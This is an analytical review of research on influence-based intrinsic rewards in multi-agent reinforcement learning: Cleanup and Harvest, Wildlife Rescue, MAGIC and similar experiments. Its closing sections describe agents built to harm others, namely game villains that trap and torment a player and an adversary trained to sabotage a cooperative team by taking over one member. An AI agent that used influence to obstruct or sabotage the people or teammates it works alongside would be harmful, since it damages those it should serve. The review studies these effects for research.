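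One possible explanation is that the influence reward helps agents learn, whatever they are learning. Training updates get noisier as the number of agents grows, because each agent's reward depends on what all the others do. Jaques and colleagues suggest that influence reduces this noise by making the agents' actions depend on one another. If an agent's action helps predict what its neighbours will do, the agent can more easily work out which of its actions led to a good result. This would help a group in any game where plain learners fail through poor coordination, and plain learners do fail in Cleanup and Harvest.

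In Cleanup, the influence reward does little to encourage cleaning directly, because it measures only how other agents respond in the same timestep or the next one. Clean water brings apples, and apples change what everyone does, but most of that effect comes later, once the apples have grown and the other agents have noticed them.

Environmental reward also limited what influencers could gain by misbehaving. In the best basic Cleanup run, the influence weight was 0.146 and the measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 1 bit for each influenced agent. If environmental reward had a weight of 1, an influencer with four influenced agents could earn at most about 0.58 points per timestep from influence, which is less than an apple was worth. The influence reward could still matter a good deal because it was available at every timestep and apples were not, but an influencer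 would rarely have gained by giving up an apple to obstruct another agent.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, attribute the communication that emerged in the 2019 experiments to the task's own reward, which gave the agents something to coordinate about. They call this reward "shared by all agents", though in Cleanup and Harvest each agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected itself. They wanted to know whether agents would interact with no task reward at all.

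In an experiment by Fernando and colleagues, two agents move around a circle and sense a crossing whenever they meet each other, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a set distance. They can't tell from a crossing alone which of the three they met. One reward the researchers tried was mutual information in both directions, so each agent gained by influencing the other and by being influenced. Rewards for this kind of reciprocal interaction led agents to seek each other out, while a reward for curiosity alone did not. The influenced agents in the best basic Cleanup run had a similar double incentive. But agents on the circle have nothing to gain or lose except the intrinsic reward, so the experiment shows that such rewards can bring agents together, but not how agents treat each other when they compete for food.

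Tuning is another reason to expect cooperative results. Jaques and colleagues probably chose the best settings by collective reward, which favours settings under which the group did well. Suppose, for illustration, that the influence reward produced obstruction under nine settings in ten and cooperation under the tenth. A random search of 30 settings would find at least one cooperative setting 96% of the time, and that setting would appear in the results. Jaques and colleagues also plotted the five best settings for each experiment and found that the influence groups kept their advantage. This makes it less likely that the advantage came from a single lucky setting, but those five were still selected from the top. Results for all the settings, including the worst, would better show what the reward does when nobody has tuned it for cooperation.

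Jaques and colleagues also tuned the comparison groups, using an equally large search over the settings that all the groups shared, so those groups benefited from the same selection. The influence groups had extra settings, such as the number of influencers, the influence weight and the divergence measure. Tuning alone therefore doesn't explain why the influence groups beat the plain learners, but it does make the results a poor guide to how often influence rewards go wrong.

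Finally, the influence weight rose gradually. The best schedules appear to have taken 140 million steps in both basic runs, and 40 million steps for Cleanup and 226 million for Harvest in the model-of-others runs. Agents could therefore learn to collect apples before influence counted for much, and an influencer that can already collect apples risks losing some if it starts a feud. However, Jaques and colleagues mention that the gradual rise sometimes delayed the improvement in the influence groups' scores, as one would expect if the influence reward caused the improvement.

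### What the group total leaves out

Collective reward is a sum, so it doesn't show how much each agent earned. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to maximise the whole group's reward directly, the agents achieved high totals in both games, but the division was extremely unequal. In Cleanup, every setting they tried that gave a total above 20 points left at least one of the five agents at zero or below.

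Another problem with Harvest is that collective reward can rise when one agent goes without apples. Jaques and colleagues found very high collective reward in runs where one agent had failed to learn to pick apples, because fewer agents were then depleting the orchard. They called this a spurious solution and excluded every Harvest run in which it occurred, as Hughes and colleagues had done.

This was a sensible way to stop failed learning from counting as cooperation. But the totals look the same whether an agent collects nothing because it never learned how or because another agent keeps it out of the orchard. If an influencer had ever shut out a rival completely, Jaques and colleagues would probably have excluded that run. They don't say how many runs they excluded, or whether more of them came from the influence groups.

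Punishment can also raise the total reward in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues got their largest improvement there from agents that lost reward when others earned more than they did. These agents fined those that over-picked, and one punishing agent in a group of five was enough to raise the total. So the total can be high in Harvest even when some agents control others by punishing them.

Each hit with the beam takes 51 points from the group, so agents in a group that ended with 1,073 points can't have hit one another often. They may still have kept their distance because they had learned that they would be hit if they came close.

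As a check on inequality, Jaques and colleagues multiplied each total by $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2N \sum_i e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is agent $i$'s environmental reward and $N$ is the number of agents. $G$ is zero when all agents earn the same. The influence groups still had the highest final scores after this adjustment, so their advantage over the comparison groups didn't come from one agent taking nearly all the reward.

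However, the adjustment is quite forgiving. The table applies it to the best Cleanup total, 392, for four invented ways of dividing the points.

| Division among five agents | $1 - G$ | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| All five earn the same | 1.0 | 392 |
| Four share equally, one gets nothing | 0.8 | 314 |
| Two share equally, three get nothing | 0.4 | 157 |
| One gets everything | 0.2 | 78 |

Plain learners in Cleanup scored 89 in total, so their adjusted score could have been at most 89, and only if they had divided the points equally. An influence group would easily have scored higher even if three of its agents had only cleaned and earned nothing while the other two ate.

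The most useful figures for testing sign indifference would be separate totals for influencers and influenced agents in the basic experiment. If the influenced agents earned more than they would have in a group of plain learners, influence was probably good for them. Jaques and colleagues report only group totals for this experiment, which would not show whether the influencers took most of the gain.

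### Did influencers become less predictable?

The 2019 experiments bear indirectly on the second claim, that influence rewards encourage unpredictability. Jaques and colleagues tuned the weight of the ordinary entropy bonus separately for each kind of group. If the influence reward already encourages randomness, groups that receive it should need a smaller bonus.

The table gives the best weights on the entropy bonus for actions. The middle column is for comparison agents with the same design but no influence reward.

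| Experiment and game | Plain learners | Same design, no influence reward | With influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Cleanup | 0.00176 | 0.00176 | 0.00025 |
| Basic, Harvest | 0.00069 | 0.00184 | 0.00025 |
| Model of others, Cleanup | 0.00176 | 0.00176 | 0.00176 |
| Model of others, Harvest | 0.00069 | 0.00495 | 0.00223 |
| Communication, Cleanup | 0.00176 | 0.00025 | 0.00305 |
| Communication, Harvest | 0.00069 | 0.00017 | 0.00220 |

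The basic experiment fits the prediction, since the best entropy weight in Cleanup was about a seventh as large with the influence reward as in either comparison group. The model-of-others experiment doesn't fit it. In that experiment, all three groups had the same best weight in Cleanup, and in Harvest the weight with the influence reward was lower than in one comparison group and three times higher than in the other.

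The communication experiment gives an idea of how much the best entropy weights vary for other reasons. The influence reward there applied only to messages, so it gave agents no direct reason to vary their actions. Yet the best entropy weight for actions was about twelve times higher with the influence reward than in otherwise similar groups without it. Since a twelvefold difference can appear where the theory predicts nothing in particular, a sevenfold difference in the predicted direction is weak evidence for the theory.

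The basic results in Cleanup and Harvest may amount to a single result, because the best influence runs in both games used the same learning rates and schedule and almost the same entropy weight. One setting seems to have done well in both.

The lower entropy weight may also have had more to do with the influenced agents than with the influencer. Only one agent in five was an influencer in the best Cleanup run, and the table of settings lists a single entropy weight for the whole group. A lower weight makes the other four agents' responses less random, which increases the influence on them. It could therefore help an influencer earn more reward without making the influencer any less predictable.

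The relative sizes of the rewards don't suggest a simple substitution either. If each of an influencer's actions always produced its own distinct response, the influence reward would be an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$. In the best basic Harvest run, $\beta$ was 0.224, about 900 times the ordinary entropy weight of 0.00025. For an influencer with that much control over others, raising the ordinary weight to 0.00176 would have made little difference.

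Measuring the entropy of the trained policies directly, with and without the influence reward, would be much better, but Jaques and colleagues don't report this. The one influencer they describe in detail stood still most of the time while its companions wandered at random, so an outside observer would have found it the most predictable agent in the game. It could still have been unpredictable to a neighbour that couldn't see the apples.

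### Attempts to repeat the result

Independent tests have been less encouraging than the original experiments. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined rewards based on curiosity and empowerment and tested several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest. With PPO as the training algorithm, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards made a significant difference, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. However, Heemskerk didn't tune the settings, while the original results depended on an extensive search over them.

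Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, gave all five agents a tuned influence reward based on a model of the other agents. They compared these groups with several alternatives, all trained with PPO. In Cleanup, the influence reward was only marginally better than plain learning and about as good as a standard curiosity reward, which an agent gets for reaching situations it predicts badly. The groups that did best, by a large margin, had agents that could observe everyone's rewards and mostly had a strong built-in preference for helping others. In Harvest, most methods did about equally well, and plain learners had little trouble.

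Because a curiosity reward has nothing to do with influence, its tie with the influence reward may mean that both help by making exploration more varied, which gives agents more chances to discover that cleaning increases their reward. Xiang and colleagues found that groups that cleaned more waste earned more, with a correlation of 0.88. If exploration explains the benefit, the influence reward would help by encouraging unpredictable behavior, not because influence is cooperative.

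However, their training lasted at most a million steps, because they were interested in agents that learn quickly. That is less than 3% of the shortest schedule over which the influence weight rose in the original model-of-others runs. Their result suggests that the influence reward doesn't help much early on, but the original gains might still have appeared with longer training. No independent group seems to have repeated the 2019 experiments with the original algorithm, length of training and tuning, so the evidence for the large improvements still comes from one team.

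Newer methods for social dilemmas tend to keep the comparison with alternative actions but change what it measures. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the affected agent makes the comparison. It estimates how much another agent's action raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with an average over what the other might have done. It then gives part of its reward to the agents that helped it and nothing to those that harmed it. Because an agent knows its own rewards, it can tell help from harm without access to anyone else's. Kong and colleagues report that this method beat the alternatives they tested in several dilemmas, including a small version of Cleanup.

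*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* argues that the 2019 reward has limited use for encouraging cooperation because KL divergence can't steer another agent towards behaviour that earns better returns. Its replacement keeps a running balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed the rewarded agent, minus what the rewarded agent has already reciprocated. The reward for an action is this balance multiplied by the action's effect on the other agent's expected return. If the balance is −2, an action that lowers the other agent's return by 2 gets a reward of 4, and one that raises it by 2 gets −4. The reward therefore distinguishes helping from harming, and deliberately encourages harm as a punishment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, this retaliation led purely self-interested learners to cooperate.

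## Experiments in which strong influence lowered the team's return

In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent collects its own apples, so a group total can hide harm to one member. In a fully cooperative task, every agent receives the same reward, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way lowers the team's return, which is the total reward the team earns in an episode. Several research groups have used such tasks to test whether agents that influence each other more also work together better.

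### Two agents and three animals

Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, studied a game called Wildlife Rescue, in which two agents chase a tiger, a deer and a cat. An agent that catches an animal can hold it for a limited time while its partner catches up. At the end, both agents receive the same reward, which depends on the animal each has caught:

| | Partner has tiger | Partner has deer | Partner has cat |
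|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent has tiger** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent has deer** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent has cat** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If one agent has the tiger and the other has nothing, the team loses 30 points. If one agent alone catches a deer, the team loses 30 or 10 points, depending on which agent has it. A cat caught alone earns nothing.

Rescuing the tiger together is the best outcome, but trying for it is risky for an agent that can't yet predict its partner. If the partner ends up with each animal equally often, going for the tiger earns −6.3 points on average, the deer −5.7 and the cat 3.7. Agents therefore have good reason to start with the cat, but to do well they must later abandon a kind of cooperation that already works.

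Li and colleagues compared a plain learner with their own method and two methods that maximise mutual information, VM3 and SIC. VM3 maximises it between the two agents' simultaneous actions. SIC gives both agents the same random signal and maximises the mutual information between that signal and their behaviour.

Both VM3 and SIC settled on the inferior rescues more often than Li and colleagues' method did. The comparison covers 1,000 episodes from each of ten training runs, but Li and colleagues chart the frequencies without stating percentages. They also measured how strongly the agents' behaviour was correlated in each type of rescue. With VM3 and SIC, the agents' behaviour could be at least as correlated when they rescued the deer or the cat together as when they rescued the tiger.

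VM3 and SIC differ from the influence reward because they reward correlation without comparing an agent's actual action with others it might have taken. VM3 is more similar to the influence reward, which on average is also the mutual information between two agents' actions. Li and colleagues discuss the 2019 influence reward but don't test it.

### Why mutual information does not favour the tiger

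The problem appears in a simplified version of the game in which one agent commits to an animal and its partner sees the choice before making its own. The table compares four hypothetical ways of playing, using the published payoffs.

| How the agents choose | Mutual information | Average team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both always take the tiger | 0 bits | 11 |
| Both take the deer or both take the cat, at even odds | 1 bit | 6 |
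| Both take the same animal, each of the three equally often | 1.58 bits | 7.7 |
| One takes the tiger and the other the deer, in random roles | 1 bit | −30 |

The best policy, always rescuing the tiger, has no mutual information because it is completely predictable. The last policy leads to a very bad outcome every time, but it has as much mutual information as matching on the deer and the cat. In the real game, the methods measure correlation while the agents move around, so even agents that always rescue the tiger would show some mutual information.

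Li and colleagues also found that a mutual-information reward could reinforce either good or bad cooperation, depending on the recordings used to train its estimator. They trained a neural network on recordings of successful tiger rescues to estimate the mutual information between the state of the game and the agents' joint actions. New agents rewarded according to its estimates quickly learned to rescue the tiger. When they instead trained the network on recordings of agents that both caught the cat, the new agents settled on that inferior outcome.

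To separate helpful influence from harmful influence, Li and colleagues sort episodes by the team's return. An episode goes into the good store if its return beats both the recent average and the worst return already there, and into the bad store otherwise. Agents earn extra reward for mutual information that resembles the good store and lose reward for mutual information that resembles the bad one. In one test, the researchers took agents that had settled on an inferior rescue and began to penalise the mutual information in their behaviour after 2 million timesteps. These agents' reward gradually rose above that of agents trained without the penalty.

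Mutual information was sometimes useful without this sorting. In Predator Prey, a game in which agents chase a faster target, VM3 was the only other method that learned to coordinate 24 predators, although it took three times as long as Li and colleagues' method. But in tasks with sparse rewards, maximising mutual information alone made the underlying learner perform worse. Li and colleagues explain that when the task rarely gives a reward, the added reward has more influence on what the agents learn, and they quickly settle into inferior ways of cooperating.

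VM3 also never learned to capture any animal in the main Wildlife Rescue benchmark, but that failure has a different cause. Li and colleagues traced it to double Q-learning, a technique that prevents a learner from overestimating future rewards but can make it underestimate rare successes. They removed the technique when they compared rescue choices, so it doesn't explain why VM3 settled on inferior animals in that comparison.

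### Doors that lead nowhere

Influence can also waste a team's time without obstructing anyone. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the two exploration bonuses mentioned earlier, one based on information (EITI) and one based on value (EDTI). For a given step, the bonuses are

$$\text{EITI} = \ln \frac{p}{\bar p}, \qquad \text{EDTI} = u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{\bar p}{p}\right)V_2$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the partner's next state given what both agents are doing, and $\bar p$ is its probability given only the partner's state and action. $V_2$ is the partner's expected total reward afterwards, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $u_2$ is a curiosity reward the partner earns for reaching unfamiliar states.

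Suppose an agent stands on a switch that opens a door, and this raises the probability that its partner enters the next room to 1, from an average of 0.5. EITI gives the agent $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whatever is in the room. If we ignore curiosity and discounting, EDTI gives it half the value of being in the room, which is 500 if the room leads to a reward of 1,000 and zero if it leads to no reward.

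Wang and colleagues built a maze much like this example, with three doors, only one of which leads to the room where the team earns its reward. One switch opens all three doors, and a switch inside each room opens that room's door. Of these six combinations of switch and door, only two help the team. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still treated the three doors alike, while EDTI identified the two useful combinations and earned a higher return.

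They tested both bonuses in five tasks, all with a shared reward, and reported the scores as learning curves.

| Task | What earns the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Each agent holds a door open for the other (1,000 points) | Both learned it, and EITI identified the useful places sooner |
| Secret-room | The three-door maze (1,000) | EDTI did better |
| Push-box | Two agents push a heavy box to the wall together (1,000) | Both did much better than other methods, which rarely earned anything |
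| Island | Two agents collect treasure (10 each) or catch a dangerous beast together (300) | Both learned to catch the beast quickly |
| Large-island | Four agents face a stronger beast (600) | Both did better than the methods they were compared with |

According to Wang and colleagues, EITI does better when every opportunity for influence also leads to reward, and EDTI does better otherwise. EDTI has to learn the value of the partner's future states, which takes time. In Pass, the EITI bonus picked out the switches and the door within 100 updates, but the EDTI bonus took up to 2,100.

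Wang and colleagues also tried the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, with a curiosity reward added. Agents trained this way did not learn the winning strategy in Pass within 9,000 updates, possibly because standing on a switch mainly changes where the partner can go, while the influence reward measures only changes in what the partner chooses to do.

### Measuring the size of an influence separately from its value

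*MAGIC* has the most detailed results on this question, because its method calculates the size of an agent's effect on its teammates separately from whether the team benefits.

The method's learned model predicts three timesteps ahead, and only the agent's first action differs between the actual and replacement futures. After that, every agent in the model follows its current policy, so the effect includes teammates' reactions. The effect score $c$ is the average distance between teammates' predicted states in the actual and replacement futures, such as their positions and speeds, or their health in a combat game. The software rescales this distance and caps it at 5.

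Knocking a teammate off course scores the same as clearing its way if both change its future by the same amount. To tell them apart, the method uses the team's advantage:

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the team's reward for the step, and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the total rewards the team could expect before and after the step. A positive advantage $A$ means the step went better than expected. The software rescales $A$ to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then converts it to a gate $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The influencer's extra reward is $0.05 \times \kappa \times c$.

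The gate is 0.5 for an average step, 0.73 for a step one standard deviation better, and 0.27 for a step one standard deviation worse. Harmful influence therefore earns less extra reward, but still some. An action in the worse step earns more extra reward than one in the better step if its effect on teammates is more than 2.7 times as large. The harmful action also lowers the team's environmental reward, so the influencer's total reward may still be lower.

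All agents share one gate at each timestep, so an agent that hinders a teammate can still earn a large extra reward if the rest of the team has a good step. *MAGIC* also tests giving each agent its own gate, based on how its action compares with the replacements. In Predator Prey, these separate gates scored slightly lower than the shared one (55.9 against 57.6), and their results varied more from run to run.

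The paper also proves that the extra reward cannot change which policy is best, as long as the best policy beats every other by a large enough margin. With the Predator Prey settings, that margin is 25 points. The agents in that game move continuously, so some slightly different policy will always score almost as well as the best one, and the guarantee will hardly ever apply.

### Removing the gate

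The experiments compare the full method with versions that each lack one part. The table gives the average return in Predator Prey and the percentage of battles won in three scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one soldier.

| Method | Predator Prey | Corridor | 5m_vs_6m | MMM2 | StarCraft average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.6 | 83.4% | 95.6% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
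| No gate | 47.3 | 77.5% | 91.8% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Gate, but effects over one timestep only | 41.8 | 73.1% | 92.4% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Plain learner | 34.1 | 54.8% | 90.5% | 81.4% | 75.6% |

Removing the gate lowered the score in every task, so rewarding influence regardless of its value was worse than rewarding it mainly when the team did well. The ungated method still beat the plain learner in every task, and kept 56% of the full method's improvement in Predator Prey and 67% in StarCraft. In 5m_vs_6m, though, its lead was only 1.3 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

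Measuring effects over three timesteps instead of one mattered more than the gate in Predator Prey and in the StarCraft average. The benefit of an action such as giving way may take several steps to appear, and a one-step measure misses it.

The ungated method did worse than the plain learner in one experiment, which added random noise to the agents' positions and speeds in Predator Prey. At the highest noise level, the ungated method scored 14.2, the plain learner 21.4 and the gated method 22.8. However, the model's estimates at that level barely separated actions with large effects from actions with small ones, so the ungated agents were mostly earning extra reward for prediction errors. The result is therefore evidence about badly measured influence more than about strong influence. The gap between the ungated method and the plain learner is also uncertain, because each method had only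 five runs and the scores varied widely (standard deviations of 6.8 and 4.5, respectively).

The gate did not always prevent bad measurements from hurting performance. When the model predicted ten timesteps ahead instead of three, its errors accumulated until it could no longer identify the larger effects. The gated method won 68.2% of StarCraft battles on average, compared with 75.6% for the plain learner.

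### How the 2019 influence reward scored

The appendix of *MAGIC* also has results for the 2019 influence reward in four small cooperative tasks. In Cooperative Navigation, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Cooperative Competitive, a team plays against opponents, and the appendix reports only the team's return. In both tasks, scores closer to zero are better.

| Added reward | Predator Prey | Predator Prey, ten agents | Cooperative Navigation | Cooperative Competitive |
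|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain learner) | 34.1 | 15.3 | −24.5 | −2.3 |
| 2019 influence reward | 42.9 | 26.8 | −23.9 | −1.3 |
| Mutual information sorted by return | 44.6 | 31.5 | −25.2 | −1.2 |
| Single-step causal influence | 45.4 | 34.9 | −22.8 | −1.1 |
| Gated influence over three timesteps | 57.6 | 51.2 | −18.8 | −0.7 |

The third row is Li and colleagues' method, and the fourth is the situation-based method of Du and colleagues.

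Teams did better with the 2019 reward than with no added reward in all four tasks, although the difference in Cooperative Navigation is small compared with the variation between runs. So these tests show only that other rewards helped more, not that the 2019 reward made any team worse. Du and colleagues had earlier found that teams earned more with their method than with the 2019 reward in both Predator Prey and Cooperative Navigation, with three, four and five agents.

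These scores may not come from the exact 2019 formula. The underlying learner, MADDPG, trains deterministic policies and adds random noise for exploration. Such policies would earn no influence reward under an own-policy baseline, so the researchers must have either counted the exploration noise as part of the policy or found alternative actions in some other way.

Having a way to tell helpful influence from harmful did not guarantee a better result either. Across six StarCraft scenarios, agents trained with Du and colleagues' reward, which does not distinguish the two, won 78.1% of battles on average, compared with 73.3% for the plain learner. Agents trained with Li and colleagues' method, which sorts episodes by return, won 69.4% and did worse than the plain learner in five of the six scenarios. These figures come from *MAGIC*, which presents a competing method and used official or recommended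 settings for both methods where these were available. Li and colleagues reported improvements in StarCraft when they added their method to other learners, so its poor results here may be due to combining it with this learner.

### Why an unsigned reward often helped

In all these tasks, the team's reward distinguishes helpful influence from harmful influence, which the influence reward does not do. The influence reward can bring agents to places where they affect each other, and they can then learn from the team's reward what to do there.

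This division of labour suits tasks that a lone agent can't complete. In Push-box, for example, neither agent can move the box without the other, so influence and success nearly coincide. On the island, agents do best if they attack the beast together instead of spreading out to collect treasure, and they affect each other by sharing the beast's attacks. Such tasks favour influence rewards because their designers chose to make cooperation necessary.

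The environmental reward can't correct the agents if it is too rare or too small compared with the influence reward. Li and colleagues found that mutual information made learning worse in tasks with sparse rewards, which fits the first problem. Du and colleagues' results suggest that the relative size of the rewards matters too. They tried five weights on their influence reward in Predator Prey. A weight of 0.01 gave the team a higher return than 0 or 0.001, but the return was lower at 0.1 and 0.5 than at 0.01.

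Du and colleagues' reward measures only how much an agent's action can affect a teammate. They describe it as encouraging agents to explore states that positively affect others, but any tendency toward positive effects has to come from the team's reward.

### Influence on an agent with interests of its own

The gate in *MAGIC* and the sorting in Li and colleagues' method both depend on the team's return. This is enough to distinguish helping from harming in a fully cooperative task, where an influenced agent gains whenever the team gains. But in a social dilemma or a mixed group, the team can gain while the influenced agent loses.

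Suppose an influencer gets another agent to do a job that earns the team 8 points, but the other agent privately loses 5. If the team's return leaves out private losses, the gate gives this step a high value. As in the payoff swap, a private loss that doesn't change the other agent's choices doesn't change the effect score. The influencer's extra reward would therefore be the same if the other agent lost 500 points or gained 5. If the designer subtracts the private loss from the team's return, the team is still 3 points ahead, and the gate can still favour the influence.

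EDTI could avoid part of this problem because it uses the influenced agent's own expected reward. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, that reward combines the shared team reward with the agent's curiosity reward, so the tests do not show how the method would work when agents have competing interests.

The Cooperative Competitive task includes agents with opposing interests, but *MAGIC* measures effects only on teammates and calculates the gate from the cooperative team's return. If an agent pushed an opponent out of a teammate's way, its extra reward would be the same however much the opponent lost.

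## Experiments in which influence was put to hostile use

In the team tasks, the shared reward steered influence towards helping. If an influence measure favours neither helping nor harming, it should be just as useful to an agent built to obstruct others. Two groups of researchers have built such agents, one to make better villains for video games and the other to find out how badly a single saboteur could disrupt a team that had learned to cooperate.

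### Transfer empowerment

Game designers usually script villains by hand, so the villains cope badly with anything the script didn't foresee. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, replaced the script with a score. Before each move, the software works out where each available action could lead and picks the one with the highest expected score:

$$0.5\,E_{\text{own}} - 0.5\,E_{\text{player}} + 0.1\,E_{\text{transfer}}$$

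The first two terms are the empowerment of the game character and of the player, each a channel capacity from an agent's actions to its own later observations. The third is transfer empowerment, the capacity from the character's actions to the player's later observations:

$$E_{\text{transfer}} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S_{\text{player}})$$

Here $A$ is the character's next few moves (three by default) and $S_{\text{player}}$ is what the player observes afterwards.

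The researchers included this term to keep the character within reach of the player, so that if it can't yet reduce the player's empowerment, it might soon be able to.

Like the influence reward, transfer empowerment doesn't depend on whether a change is good for the player. In this game the player can observe its own health, and healing can't raise health above the maximum. The table is an invented example that covers only the health reading, one move ahead. The character can always choose to do nothing.

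| Character's abilities | Player unhurt | Player injured |
|---|---|---|
| Heal by one unit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Hit for one unit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Heal or hit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

Healing an unhurt player changes nothing, so a healer has no influence until somebody gets hurt. A character that could heal and hit, and that maximised only transfer empowerment, would have a reason to injure the player and keep the player injured.

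### Villains in a dungeon

Guckelsberger and colleagues tested their score in a simple dungeon game, where the player has to reach a goal tile and the two sides take turns. In the first arena, a wall with a gap at each end divides the room. With a ranged weapon and the default weights, the character stayed in its own half and shot the player dead if the player came in. The researchers then changed the weight on the player's empowerment from −0.5 to −1, cut the weight on the character's own empowerment to almost zero, and kept the weight on transfer empowerment at 0.1. With these weights, the character chased the player and shot from behind.

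The second arena is a platform surrounded by lava, which takes one unit of health per turn. By default, the character walked up to the player and got in the way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back.

The researchers then gave the character the ability to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, but whenever the player was close to death, it healed them just enough to keep them alive, and never enough to let them get back to the platform. The researchers compare this behavior to a super-villain's and explain that a living victim gives the character more to control, which raises its own empowerment. When they reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die.

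Transfer empowerment, like the influence reward, favours keeping the victim alive, since a dead player observes nothing. But at a weight of 0.1, it was evidently too weak to keep the player alive on its own.

The influence term helped the villain most in the third arena. The player had to walk down a corridor covered by three turrets that shoot arrows, while the villain stood behind a wall, next to tiles that trigger the turrets. The villain's own empowerment did not indicate which tile to use. Transfer empowerment was highest on and around the tiles whose turrets could hit the player, and the villain stepped on those tiles as the player passed. If the turrets had healed an injured player instead, transfer empowerment would have been highest in the same places.

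The researchers present the study as a qualitative exploration. They describe behaviour and provide videos, but report no scores or success rates. They chose the combinations of abilities that changed the behaviour most, tried only a few sets of weights, and controlled the player themselves. They report no run without the transfer term, so the study doesn't show how much of the villainy depends on that term.

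### The companion had a larger influence weight

Two years earlier, the same approach had produced a helper. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion that supports the player in a similar dungeon. (NPC stands for non-player character.) It used the same three terms:

| Term | Companion (2016) | Villain (2018) |
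|---|---|---|
| Player's empowerment | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Character's own empowerment | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Transfer empowerment | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The weight on transfer empowerment is positive in both, and three times larger in the companion. Only the term for the player's own empowerment changes sign.

Both characters approached the player, but the villain moved next to it and blocked its path. The companion tended to stand diagonal to the player, close enough to help, because standing directly in front would have lowered the player's empowerment. When the player left through a narrow corridor, the companion followed only if the transfer weight was at least 0.3. The corridor allowed few moves, so a companion maximizing only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the room.

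As long as the weight on the player's empowerment was positive, the companion killed an enemy that threatened the player, whatever the other two weights were. If the player was one hit from death, the companion gave up its own life to save the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues say that a companion with zero weight on the player's empowerment would not care about the player. That isn't obvious if the companion still gave weight to transfer empowerment, which also depends on the player being alive to observe something. They describe no run with these settings.

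The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flipping one sign, because the other weights also changed, the villain looked three moves ahead instead of two, and the companion ignored the possibility that the player might kill it. Even so, the researchers produced a villain without reversing the influence term.

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues make the choice of sign explicit in a theoretical paper, *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. Their general formula has a plus or minus sign in front of every other agent's empowerment and no transfer term. They also point out that a minus sign needn't mean harm in the long run. For example, a drawing program might limit a person to thick brushes for a while so that the person learns to use them well.

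### A saboteur in a trained team

The dungeon villain uses capacities rather than the mutual information behind the influence reward. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023; not the Li and colleagues who studied Wildlife Rescue) tested mutual information in a hostile agent in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. Before anyone relied on a cooperative team, they wanted to measure how badly it could fail.

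The researchers froze the policies of trained teams and gave an adversary control of one member. The adversary was trained with a reward for making the team perform badly. It had no access to the other agents' networks, so it learned to predict their next actions from what it had observed.

An adversary rewarded for mutual information often did less damage than one with no influence term, even though an agent with more influence should be able to do more. Researchers tested the reward at four weights, using the measure from Jaques and colleagues, and the damage decreased as the weight increased.

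To explain this, Li, Guo and colleagues split the mutual information into two terms, $H(B) - H(B\,|\,A)$, where $A$ is the adversary's action and $B$ is a victim's next action. They call the contribution of $H(B)$ minority influence, after work in social psychology on how a few people can sway many, and that of $-H(B\,|\,A)$ majority influence. An adversary can increase the mutual information by reducing $H(B\,|\,A)$, and the easiest way may be to fit its own actions to what the victims were going to do anyway. It then has high mutual information with its victims but does them little damage.

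An invented example shows the problem. A victim goes left or right, and the adversary either copies it or leads it.

| Adversary | Victim | $H(B)$ | $H(B\,\vert\,A)$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | Chooses at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Copies the victim | Chooses at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always goes left | Follows the adversary | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
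| Moves at random | Follows the adversary | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Mutual information is 1 bit whether an agent copies the other or leads it. So when each policy can respond to the other, mutual information doesn't show which agent is influencing which, or whether the influence helps or harms.

The basic version of the 2019 reward avoids this confusion because its response table comes from the influenced agent's own network. An agent that would have gone left regardless has identical rows in that table, so copying it earns nothing. The risk arises when an agent has to estimate the table from observed behaviour, as the adversary did here and agents did in the model-of-others experiment. Conditioning on the current situation removes some of the false influence, but it may not account for what the other agents remember from earlier timesteps.

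Li, Guo and colleagues therefore dropped $H(B\,|\,A)$ and kept $H(B)$. In the table, $H(B)$ stays at 1 bit when the adversary starts copying, but rises from 0 to 1 bit when the adversary starts leading its follower in random directions. However, $H(B)$ is not a pure measure of influence either, since it is 1 bit in the first row, where the adversary affects nobody. In the gate game, an adversary that always left the gate half open would earn no influence reward, but $H(B)$ would be 1 bit because the other agent would advance half the time. $H(B)$ can therefore reward an adversary for keeping its victims undecided.

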